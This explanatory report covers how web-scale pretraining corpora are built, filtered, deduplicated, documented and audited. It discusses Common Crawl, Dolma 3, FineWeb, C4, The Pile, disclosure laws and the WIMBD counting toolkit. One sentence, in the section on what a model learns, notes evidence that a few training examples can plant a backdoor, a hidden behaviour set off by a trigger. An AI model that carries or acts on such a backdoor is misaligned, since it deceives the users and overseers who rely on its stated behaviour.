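# Tools for Searching and Characterizing Web-Scale Pretraining Corpora

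## What is a pretraining corpus, and why does nobody know all that is in it?

A pretraining corpus is the large collection of text a language model learns from before its developers tune it for conversation or another use. The model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of a word. Developers take most of this text from the public web and add books, program code, scientific papers and encyclopedias. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) compares the Brown Corpus of 1967, which has one million tokens, with a 2024 web corpus of 1.4 trillion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's technical report, gives 20.7 trillion tokens for a single model. People cannot read that much, so developers use programs to select the text, and researchers have had to build other programs to find out what the selected text contains.

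Suppose a web page consists of one sentence, "The ferry leaves at nine." The page is a document, meaning one item of a corpus; a book or a code file is also a document. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might split the sentence into six tokens, five words and the full stop. Another tokenizer might split "ferry" in two and produce seven. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "ferry leaves at" is a 3-gram under the first tokenizer. An exact match is a search hit that repeats the query character for character or token for token. The query "leaves at nine" has an exact match in this document, but "departs at nine" does not. A program could look for matches by scanning the whole corpus, but that takes longer the more text there is. An index is a data structure built once from the corpus, such as a list of every document that contains "ferry", so that later searches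 don't have to scan all the text.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. The Common Crawl Foundation adds to it about once a month. The August 2026 crawl holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026). About a third of the addresses were new to the archive.

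This is a non-random sample of the web. The crawler derives each month's list of pages from earlier crawls and ranks it by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web. The operators also set a budget for each host. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, who work at the foundation, point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. The crawler also cuts off very long pages. The limit is now 5 MiB, but it was 1 MiB before March 2025, and corpora made from those older crawls lack any content past that point.

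Common Crawl distributes its pages in two forms. WARC files hold the raw HTML, and WET files hold text that a simple program has extracted from it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too much menu text and boilerplate in the WET files, so they extracted their own text from the HTML. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared WET text with the output of two dedicated extractors by training models on each. With either extractor, the average score across 22 tasks was at least 2.5 points higher than with WET text. C4, RedPajama and the first Dolma, three widely used corpora, were all built from WET files.

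The next step is filtering, which removes most of the crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's models of that name, gives the counts for their corpus, Dolma 3. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. It removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, or were repetitive. Finally, it removed documents that a language classifier did not recognize as English and cleaned the remaining text sentence by sentence. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent of the original number.

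The thresholds in such rules can greatly change how many documents are kept. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, tried two versions of the usual rules on the same 39.1 billion documents while building a two-trillion-token English corpus. The conventional thresholds kept 12.7 billion documents, while a looser set that also exempted mathematics, science and code from the rules kept 34.2 billion. One conventional rule requires a high share of alphabetic characters, which removes garbled pages but also mathematics full of formulas.

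Many pipelines then add a classifier that scores quality. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of the FineWeb corpus, a large language model rated sample pages for educational value, and those ratings were used to train a smaller classifier. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a minimum score of 3 leaves 1.3 trillion tokens, while a minimum of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion. The value of such filters is less settled than their popularity suggests. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained long enough, did better when trained on unfiltered text than on the output of any of five filters. However, the data pools in these experiments held at most 10 billion tokens, a small fraction of a real corpus.

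Deduplication removes repeated text, but definitions of repeated text vary. The makers of Dolma 3 first removed exact copies, which reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Then they removed near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different footers, which left 9.8 billion. Last, they searched for passages of 500 bytes or more that recur anywhere, and cut 14 percent of the remaining text. This last step catches repetition that comparing whole documents misses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl and was found only by searching for repeated strings.

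The usual method for near-copies, MinHash, works by chance. A hash function turns every 5-gram of a document into a number, and the program keeps the smallest. Two documents get the same smallest number with a probability equal to their similarity *s*, the share of their combined 5-grams that both contain. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8 and treated two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agreed in at least one group. The probability of that is

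1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which comes to about 5 percent for documents that are half alike, 77 percent at a similarity of three quarters, and almost certainty at nine tenths. So a "deduplicated" corpus still contains some near-copies, and it has lost some documents that were merely similar to others.

Which documents the program compares matters even more than how it compares them. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. Removing duplicates across all 96 crawls left 4 trillion, while removing them only within each crawl left 20 trillion. They kept the 20 trillion because models trained on those tokens did better.

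The last step is mixing. Web pages make up 76 percent of the final Dolma 3 mix, text from academic PDFs nearly 14 percent and code about 7 percent, with smaller shares for mathematical web pages, papers from arXiv (a repository of preprints) and Wikipedia. The developers chose these proportions based on the results of training many tiny models on different mixes. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool of available text to 409 billion in the mix, through repetition, while web text shrank from 8.1 trillion to 4.5 trillion. Some newer corpora also contain text generated by language models, which accounts for 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC.

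### Named corpora and their sizes

Published corpus sizes are hard to compare because they are counted with different tokenizers, or sometimes estimated without one. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) counted ten corpora with a single tokenizer, which splits text by the Unicode standard's rules. It found 153.6 billion tokens in C4, while Li and colleagues, who made the DCLM corpora, quote 160 billion. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens according to its makers and 1,375,278,465,557 according to Yoneda and colleagues, who used the Moses tokenizer. The 20.1 billion tokens reported in *Manacá-1B* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian-Portuguese model, are an estimate that assumes about four characters per token. A corpus can also grow without changing its name. FineWeb had 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining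 via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) puts it at more than 18.5 trillion.

None of this matters much for a sense of scale, but when someone divides the count of a phrase by the size of a corpus to get a frequency, both numbers should come from the same tokenizer.

The table below also includes some newer releases. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) is among the largest. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive license. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, the successor to The Pile, follows a similar rule.

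| Corpus | Main contents | Size | How counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | English web pages from one crawl | 153.6 billion tokens | Elazar and colleagues, Unicode rules |
| The Pile | Web pages, books and other sources | 285.8 billion tokens | Same |
| RedPajama (first version) | Web pages, books, papers and other sources | 1.02 trillion tokens | Same |
| Dolma (first version) | Web pages and curated sources | 3 trillion tokens | Rounded figure from Li and colleagues |
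| Dolma 3 Mix | Web pages, PDFs, code, papers | 5.93 trillion tokens | Olmo's own tokenizer, derived from one of OpenAI's |
| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages with high educational scores | 1.3 or 1.38 trillion tokens | Makers' figure; recount with Moses |
| DCLM-baseline | Web pages with high quality scores | 3.8 trillion tokens | Makers' figure; they counted the raw pool with the GPT-NeoX tokenizer |
| Essential-Web | Web pages, each with machine-made labels | 24 trillion tokens | Makers' figure |
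| Common Pile | Openly licensed and public-domain text | 8 TB | Bytes |
| Common Corpus | Uncopyrighted or permissively licensed text | About 2 trillion tokens | Makers' figure |

Li and colleagues built DCLM-baseline from a raw pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens, which they also released. They extracted the pool's text from web pages but did not filter it, and nobody trains a model on the whole pool.

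### Open and closed corpora

The corpora in the table are public releases, although copyright complaints have since removed some of the text, such as the books in The Pile, from official distribution. The training text of the best-known models has not been fully released. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three tiers. Developers of closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, provide access through an interface but release neither the weights (the numbers that training produces) nor the data. Developers of open-weight models, such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, let users download the weights but disclose only part of the data. For a few models, including Olmo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia, the developers publish the weights, the data and the training recipe.

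People often call a model "open" when its weights are public but its training data is not, which misleads anyone who wants to look inside the corpus. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models came with at most a coarse description of their training data. The JoyAI report gives more detail. It lists web pages, code, PDFs and synthetic text as sources and describes the cleaning steps, but readers cannot use it to look up a sentence in the corpus.

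Researchers who want to study a model whose training data isn't public sometimes use a stand-in. OpenWebText imitates the private corpus of OpenAI's GPT-2, and RedPajama imitates that of the first Llama. The stand-in and the original may each contain text that the other lacks. Even when a developer releases the data, it may not exactly match what the model was trained on. The published Dolma 3 mixes, for example, are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. An outsider who repeats a training run on the published data also won't get exactly the same model, because computers round when they add numbers, and different hardware adds them in a different order. Nobody can therefore check from the weights alone that a developer used only the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues released all the pretraining data of their 1.6-billion-parameter model, Open-1B, and fixed the order of every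 operation in the run so that outsiders can replay single steps and compare the results bit for bit. Fixing the order made the run somewhat slower.

### How it was made, what it contains, what the model learned

A reader who asks what is in a training corpus may want to know how its makers produced it, including the crawls, rules and thresholds they used. Technical reports and datasheets (standard forms for describing a dataset) give this information. The reader may instead want to know which texts the corpus contains, what subjects they cover, and whose names appear in them and how often. Elazar and colleagues observed that makers of the largest text datasets typically describe how they made them but do not document the contents.

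Even people who write every rule for building a corpus can't foresee all that it will contain, although the same programs run on the same crawl produce the same text. FineWeb deduplicated all its crawls together, starting with the newest and working backwards, so a page from 2013 survived only if no later crawl contained it. Its makers expected a cleaner corpus, but models trained on it hardly improved. They then took one crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth of its text that had survived and another on text they had discarded. The model trained on discarded text performed better. When they looked at the surviving text, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text.

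Even perfect knowledge of a corpus would not show what a model learned from it. A model may not do better on a test whose questions appear in its training data; Li and colleagues called the effect largely unclear. Rare text can also have a disproportionate effect. Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that some trigger sets off.

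Someone who has the text of a corpus can do four basic things with it. The first two are counting and searching. Counting means going through the corpus, or an index of it, and tallying something chosen beforehand, such as documents, tokens, web domains or occurrences of a phrase. Searching means retrieving the documents that match a query, exactly or loosely. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an index of 46 TB of text that supports both for exact strings, and estimates the whole of Common Crawl at about 1,000 TB.

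Labeling means having a program assign each document to categories. Essential AI labeled all 23.6 billion documents in Essential-Web, using twelve categories that cover subject, type of page, difficulty and quality. It had a large model label a sample, trained a small model to imitate those labels, and ran the small model on the whole corpus for about a week on 512 processors. The categories were fixed before the run started, and the labels are a model's judgments, which can be wrong.

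A person, or a language model in a person's place, can read a whole document without specifying in advance what it might contain. Reading is the slowest of the four methods, and people do it with samples, as FineWeb did with the text left over from 2013.

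## What do written records of a corpus tell, and what do they leave out?

Most people who use an open corpus never read much of it. They rely on its makers' documentation, which may be a research paper, a dataset card (the description page on a download site such as Hugging Face) or a standard form with fixed questions.

The best-known form is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply even a simple capacitor with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The paper's questions fall under seven headings and are worded to require more than a yes or no. An early draft grouped legal and ethical questions under their own heading, but product teams tended to avoid them there, so Gebru and colleagues spread them among the other headings. They also warned that a datasheet is not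 proof of what a dataset contains.

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed a similar form for language data, called the data statement. It mostly describes people: who wrote or spoke the text, in which variety of a language, in what situation, and who labeled it. That works for a few thousand sentences collected from known speakers. Dodge, Sap and colleagues point out in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) that information about authors is often unavailable for text crawled from the web.

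Dataset cards tend to give little detail on collection and processing, which a reader of this kind most needs. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) reports that the sections on these topics were the least complete and those on uses the most. The papers on the large open corpora are much more detailed. Those on FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma 3 give thresholds and document counts for most steps. With the code, a reader could even run the filters on one web page to see whether it passes. Deduplication is harder to check this way, because whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the corpus.

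### The datasheet for The Pile

EleutherAI, then a group of volunteers, released The Pile, a corpus of text from 22 sources, in 2021. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered a version of the datasheet questions about it in *Datasheet for the Pile*.

| Heading | What the questions cover | Some answers for The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, makers, funding | Training large language models; volunteers, no funding |
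| Composition | Kinds and number of items, errors, offensive or sensitive content | 211,043,181 documents; sensitive content likely, extent unknown |
| Collection | Method, dates, people involved, notice and consent | June to September 2020; no notice to the people in the data |
| Preprocessing | Cleaning steps, access to the raw data | Code and raw data public |
| Uses | Past and possible uses | Models such as GPT-Neo and GPT-J |
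| Distribution | License, fees, restrictions | MIT license, no fees |
| Maintenance | Host, updates, corrections | No updates planned |

The answers about EleutherAI's own work are mostly exact. For example, a programmer could repeat the group's filtering of GitHub, a site for program code, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. From GitHub, the group took only small repositories and files under 100 KB, then cut 600 GiB of matching files to 95 GiB. From Stack Exchange, it kept each question's top three answers if they had at least three upvotes.

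The authors mostly had to guess about the corpus's content. Asked whether some of the text would offend or distress a reader, they answered "probably" for 20 of the 22 sources and "probably not" for the other two, program code and generated mathematics problems. They expected the corpus to contain some health data, political opinion and government identification, but did not know how much. They answered "Not applicable" when asked whether anyone could identify individuals from the data, although one source consists of 517,401 emails between employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. The precise answers about content are the ones a program can produce, such as the number of documents and gigabytes from each source.

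Biderman and colleagues explained that at this scale it is impractical to search every text and confirm that it is what it purports to be. They also didn't fully know how other people had built some of the datasets. They didn't know how the makers of OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, had gathered it, and they knew only part of the history of Books3, which holds 196,640 books from a private file-sharing site. Two of their answers still contain the placeholder "[date]".

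Readers can't find out from The Pile's datasheet whether the corpus contains a particular article. At the time, they could download the text and search it.

### C4: checking a procedure against its result

The study by Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, was among the first to examine the contents of a web corpus whose construction method had been published. Researchers at Google had made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. They removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages that a classifier gave less than a 99 percent probability of being English, and pages containing any word on a list of "bad" words. They released scripts for recreating the corpus, but running them cost thousands of dollars.

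Dodge and colleagues put the text itself online with a searchable index. They published three versions: English pages before cleaning (1.1 billion documents), pages after every filter except the word list (395 million), and the finished C4 (365 million). These let them examine where the text came from, what it contained and what the filters had removed.

Google's patent site was the largest single source by number of tokens. The .mil domain of the US armed forces supplied 33.9 million tokens, about 0.02 percent of the corpus. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 percent led to servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 percent, although both have many millions of English speakers. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that server location is a crude proxy for an author's country, because many sites use data centers elsewhere.

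Some of the patents in C4 contain machine-generated text. Google's patent site translates foreign patents into English by machine, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filings in a language other than English. This is an upper limit on the machine-translated share, since some offices also accept translations from applicants. Some older patents had also gone through character-recognition software before translation, and that software adds misspellings and drops words. None of this is apparent from C4's filtering rules, which were meant to keep natural English.

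Dodge and colleagues also found test examples from standard benchmarks in the corpus, and they tried to trace a model's bias back to the text. A question-answering model built on C4 favored "Jewish" over "Arab" when choosing which of two people fitted a flattering description. In C4, 73.2 percent of the sentiment-bearing words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7 percent for "Arab." The model's preference is consistent with this difference, but the researchers note that they had not shown a causal link.

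The word-list filter removed any page that contained a listed word, so longer pages were more likely to be removed. It dropped 30 million of the 395 million documents, less than 8 percent, but those documents held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, more than a fifth. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the documents that remained.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of these pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers then estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model. The list had removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English.

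The dialect figures need some caution because the classifier was trained on tweets matched to census data. If it associates swearing with particular dialects, that association accounts for part of the gap. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22 percent of the former and 36 percent of the latter were neither offensive nor sexual, which is simpler evidence that the list removed harmless text. The rule and the list were already public, but their effect became visible only when someone looked at the discarded pages. Elazar and colleagues later extended this kind of inspection to ten corpora.

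### Tools for browsing smaller datasets

In 2021 two companies released tools that let people examine a dataset directly instead of reading about it. Hugging Face's Data Measurements Tool displays statistics for a text dataset, such as its most common words, text lengths, duplicates and label balance. It also shows which words occur unusually often alongside terms such as "woman" or "man." Google's Know Your Data lets users filter and group images by precomputed features. They can find, for example, that captions pair certain activities with men more often than with women.

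These tools suit datasets small enough for a few people to get to know. The program computes a fixed set of statistics, and the user looks at examples of anything odd. At one second per document, a person would need more than eleven years of nonstop reading to glance at everything in C4, which is small by current standards. The statistics can also take a lot of computation. The Data Measurements Tool can group texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together), but a neural network has to process each text to produce them. Essential AI's labeling, which took a week on 512 processors, gives an idea of how much computation that requires at web scale. Tools for web-scale corpora had to rely on simpler operations or on indexes.

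### What developers of closed models disclose

Only someone with access to the data can write a datasheet or set up a browsing tool for it. For the most widely used models, only the developer has that access, so everyone else depends on what the developer publishes.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The drop exaggerates the change in disclosure, because the 2025 index kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Five indicators concern the properties of the training data: its size, its languages, its subject domains, whether a third party has direct access, and whether an outsider could replicate it from the description. Companies met 15 percent of these on average. Eight companies, including OpenAI,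 Anthropic and Google, met none, and IBM met all five. Without IBM, the average would be about 8 percent.

Companies did somewhat better on disclosing how they acquire data, at 31 percent, though only IBM named its licensed sources. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with its test questions. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release their models' weights, each disclosed only one of the five properties, the size of their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

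Two laws now require some disclosure. One, the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The obligation began in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, with more time for older models. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) is meant as a minimum and covers public datasets, crawled websites, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For crawled text, developers must name the top 10 percent of domains by volume of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that developers can disclose less about licensed data.

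At first the large developers published little. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the obligation took effect, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both described the data only very briefly in their model cards, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has now found 80 summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* grades most of them on transparency and usefulness. The summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. The best grades go to developers that train on open data, such as Pleias and the Swiss makers of Apertus.

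The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Several are from IBM, which has the top score in the Transparency Index. The group may have missed some summaries, because there is no official registry and, as Maynard found when collecting them, each company chooses where and in what format to publish.

The grades reflect specific omissions. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), written in August, reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most listed Common Crawl as a source without giving the version. With the version, an outsider could find out whether a page was in the crawl, but not whether it survived filtering, which removes most crawled pages. A list of domains would be even less informative because it wouldn't identify individual pages. So even if every company filled in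 the template completely, nobody could use these summaries to check whether a particular document was in the training data.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency* lists the main items, including the sources, the number of data points, the period covered, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism. Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their documents on time, while xAI challenged the law's constitutionality in court. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic describe the data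 in broad categories and give little detail about particular datasets. A writer checking them for a certain novel would learn at most that the corpus may contain copyrighted works.

### Why developers keep the data secret

Competition is one reason companies withhold their corpora. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pretraining run. A rival with the finished corpus would benefit from that processing without paying for it. Companies regard even the details of their datasets as competitively sensitive, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

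Legal exposure probably matters at least as much. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books, and Reddit sued the company in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments. A list of crawled domains would help future plaintiffs, which may be why the summaries lack one. Gebru and colleagues warned in their original proposal that a datasheet could expose its makers to legal risk. EleutherAI still disclosed that Books3, since withdrawn, consisted almost entirely of copyrighted works.

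Publishing a training corpus also raises privacy concerns. Anthropic's California disclosure acknowledged that personal information enters its training data along with public web pages, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Publishing such a corpus would gather this information in one place and could preserve pages that their owners have since taken down. The harm to privacy would be far worse if the company also trained on conversations with users.

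These are good reasons for not publishing the text, but weaker ones for withholding its general makeup. The number of tokens, the share of each language and the dates of the crawls reveal nobody's personal data, and they would help a rival or a plaintiff only a little. Wan and colleagues take IBM's perfect score on data as evidence that secrecy is largely a company's own choice. But IBM's position is easier than most, because it sells to businesses that may want to know what is in a model before they buy it, and because the model in question was cheap to train.

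A developer could also keep the corpus private and let outsiders search an index for single passages. This would protect most of the developer's investment in the data but not its legal position, because authors and publishers would be among the first to search the index.

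## What did counting everything in ten corpora reveal?

Dodge and colleagues studied a single corpus closely. Two years later, two of them joined Elazar and colleagues on a project that ran the same programs over each of ten corpora, so that readers could compare the results. They posted their paper, *What's In My Big Data?*, in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. Their toolkit has the same name, or WIMBD for short. It includes an Elasticsearch index for searching the text, but most of the paper's findings come from counting.

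### How WIMBD counts

The counting programs use a standard method called map-reduce. They divide the corpus into chunks, and each processor applies the same operation, such as extracting the domain from every page's address, to its own chunk. The programs then add up the partial results. If one processor finds 40 pages from a newspaper's site and another finds 25, the total is 65.

Elazar and colleagues rented a machine with 224 processors and 882 GB of memory, although most analyses needed no more than 250 GB. Running nearly all of them on C4 took about 47 hours and cost about $443. Searching for duplicates took less than nine minutes, while measuring the sentiment of sentences about different groups of people took almost twelve hours. At the same rate per token, analyzing a corpus of 24 trillion tokens, such as Essential-Web, would take ten months on the same machine and cost about $70,000.

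An exact count needs a separate counter for every distinct value. These counters fit in memory for document lengths or for C4's 15.7 million web domains, but a large corpus contains far too many different 10-grams. Finding duplicates by keeping the text of every document would also take more than 800 GB for C4 alone.

For these cases, WIMBD uses "compressed counts". It applies a hash function to each text, and the resulting number selects one of a fixed set of counters. Because it stores the counters without the texts, it can't detect hash collisions, in which different texts share a counter.

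Suppose there are five counters, numbered 0 to 4, and the hash function assigns each 3-gram to a counter by dividing its number of letters by five and taking the remainder. "The ferry leaves" has 14 letters and "a blue door" has 9, so both go to counter 4. If the corpus contains the first phrase 300 times and the second twice, counter 4 ends at 302, and the program reports 302 for both. That is nearly right for "the ferry leaves" but 151 times the true count for "a blue door", which might then appear in a list of the most common phrases. Such a collision can only raise a count, so every count of this kind is an upper bound.

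Longer n-grams collide more because there are more different ones. A sample command in WIMBD's documentation reserves 16 GiB, enough for 4.3 billion four-byte counters. C4 has roughly 760 million different words, counting numbers, typos and stray strings, so more than four in five would have a counter to themselves. C4 also has about 150 billion 10-grams. If half of those were different, about 17 would share each counter on average. A larger table reduces collisions but uses more memory.

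WIMBD estimates the number of different words in a similar way, by marking a slot for each word and counting the marked slots at the end. Collisions make this estimate too low. The published figure for The Stack, a corpus of program code, is 4,294,966,820, which is only 476 short of 2³². The figure for mC4-en, a much larger relative of C4, is also just below 2³². Both tables were almost certainly full. If a hash function spreads *n* different words evenly over *m* slots, the expected number of marked slots is

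*m*(1 − e^(−*n*/*m*)).

Solving this for mC4-en gives about 29 billion different words, nearly seven times the published number.

The duplicate counts are much more reliable. The program computes a long hash of each document's whole text and treats documents with the same hash as identical. Elazar and colleagues repeated the count with a different random seed and got the same count for all of the more than 7 billion hashes.

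### Sources, lengths and common phrases

The sixteen analyses fall into four groups. The first covers basic statistics, such as size, web domains, dates and languages. The second covers quality, as measured by common phrases, duplicates and document lengths. The third covers social concerns, including personal information, toxic language and test questions in the data. The fourth compares the corpora with one another. The ten corpora date from 2019 to 2023 and, apart from the code in The Stack, are almost entirely in English.

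| Corpus | Contents | Documents | Tokens | Median tokens per document | Documents with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 8.0 million | 7.8 billion | 634 | 0 |
| C4 | Web pages | 365 million | 154 billion | 227 | 0 |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 3.9 billion | 2.7 trillion | 397 | 0.001% |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 432 million | 476 billion | 423 | 38% |
| The Pile | Mixed sources | 211 million | 286 billion | 361 | 66% |
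| RedPajama | Mixed sources | 930 million | 1.02 trillion | 514 | 49% |
| S2ORC | Academic papers | 11.2 million | 60 billion | 4,538 | 33% |
| peS2o | Academic papers, cleaned from S2ORC | 8.2 million | 44 billion | 4,582 | 0.4% |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 2.3 billion | 30 billion | 10 | 54% |
| The Stack | Program code | 545 million | 1.5 trillion | 430 | 0.1% |

Five of the corpora include web addresses. In C4, the New York Times has the most pages, but they make up less than 0.05 percent of the total, and half of all domains supply fewer than 1,000 tokens each. In mC4-en, more than 5 percent of documents come from google.com. About 6 percent of the captions in LAION-2B-en belong to images on the servers of Shopify, which hosts online shops.

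Elazar and colleagues also report that arxiv.org accounts for more than 12 percent of RedPajama. That figure probably doesn't hold for the whole corpus. RedPajama has almost exactly as many domains as C4 (15,658,463 against 15,668,300), and the median number of tokens per domain is 963 in one and 964 in the other. Since RedPajama contains much of C4, its domain statistics seem to describe mainly that part, apparently because little of its other web text has a web address to count.

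Four corpora include documents that contain only whitespace, with 7,533 in The Pile and 3,877 in RedPajama. The longest document in both is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, with 28,121,329 tokens. It came from Books3 and makes up about 0.01% of The Pile.

Counting the documents of each length was a good way to find text that people hadn't written. In ordinary writing the counts change smoothly from one length to the next, so a spike at a single length suggests that a program produced or cut the documents. Nearly 1 percent of the documents in The Pile are generated mathematics problems truncated to exactly 8,194 characters. OpenWebText has a spike at 100,000 characters because its makers split longer documents there. In C4, some spikes come from template pages that hashing can't find because no two are identical, such as those of a reverse phone lookup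 site, where each page has a different phone number.

The most common 10-gram in C4 is a row of ten question marks, which occurs about 9 million times. Ten periods occur 7.2 million times and ten hyphens 4.4 million. These counts are much higher than the number of separate rows in the text because the program counts a 10-gram at every position, so a row of 100 question marks adds 91 to the total. Other common 10-grams are leftovers from blog software, such as instructions for following the replies to a post. The team that built the first version of Dolma used WIMBD's findings to identify noisy text and bugs in their early deduplication code.

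Boilerplate remains common in newer collections and in other languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) lists "read more," "edit source" and "view map" among the frequent n-grams in most of its datasets. In several African languages, words from religious texts also rank near the top, which suggests that a few religious sites supply much of the text. The lists exclude n-grams with punctuation, so they can't show whether rows of question marks are still as common.

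### How many documents are copies?

Elazar and colleagues counted a document as a duplicate if another document had exactly the same text. By this measure, duplicates make up 66 percent of The Pile, 54 percent of LAION-2B-en and 49 percent of RedPajama. Much of the duplication in The Pile is deliberate. The dataset includes most of its sources more than once, and Wikipedia, for example, appears three times.

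Deduplication would remove a smaller share of documents than these percentages, because it would keep one copy of each text. The 138.7 million duplicates in The Pile are copies of 64.6 million texts, so deduplication would remove 74.1 million documents, or 35 percent of the corpus. The same calculation gives 26 percent for RedPajama and 39 percent for LAION-2B-en. The 67 percent removed as exact copies in building Dolma 3 excludes the copies that were kept, so it isn't directly comparable to WIMBD's percentages.

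The most duplicated texts are of little use to a model. OSCAR has 1.8 million copies of a notice that begins "In order to login you must be registered." The caption "Front Cover" occurs a million times in LAION-2B-en, and RedPajama has 213,922 copies of an almost empty entry for a plant name.

A corpus can contain repeated text even when WIMBD counts zero duplicates, because WIMBD compares hashes and a single extra space changes a document's hash. For example, peS2o is a cleaned version of S2ORC, but WIMBD finds no documents in common between them because the two corpora format the papers differently.

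In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured exact and near duplication in ClimbMix, a newer NVIDIA corpus of 553 million documents and about 400 billion tokens, before testing search agents on it. Only 3.04 percent of the documents had an exact copy, but 39.6 percent had an exact or near-copy, defined as a document that shared at least 70 percent of the pair's combined 5-grams. They searched for copies using MinHash with 73 groups of 7 hash functions, which finds 99.8 percent of pairs at that threshold, compared with about 56 percent for FineWeb's settings. They then compared each candidate pair directly to remove false matches.

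The most copied text in ClimbMix, with 6,377 copies, is an empty widget from a portal for academic research. Another 1,624 documents contain the same words but differ from it by one space or similar character, so exact matching treats them as a separate text. Very short documents are the most likely to have exact copies. Almost 20 percent of those under 32 tokens do, compared with 0.3 percent of those over 16,384. Removing exact copies from ClimbMix would therefore delete mostly short fragments and leave the longer near-copies in place.

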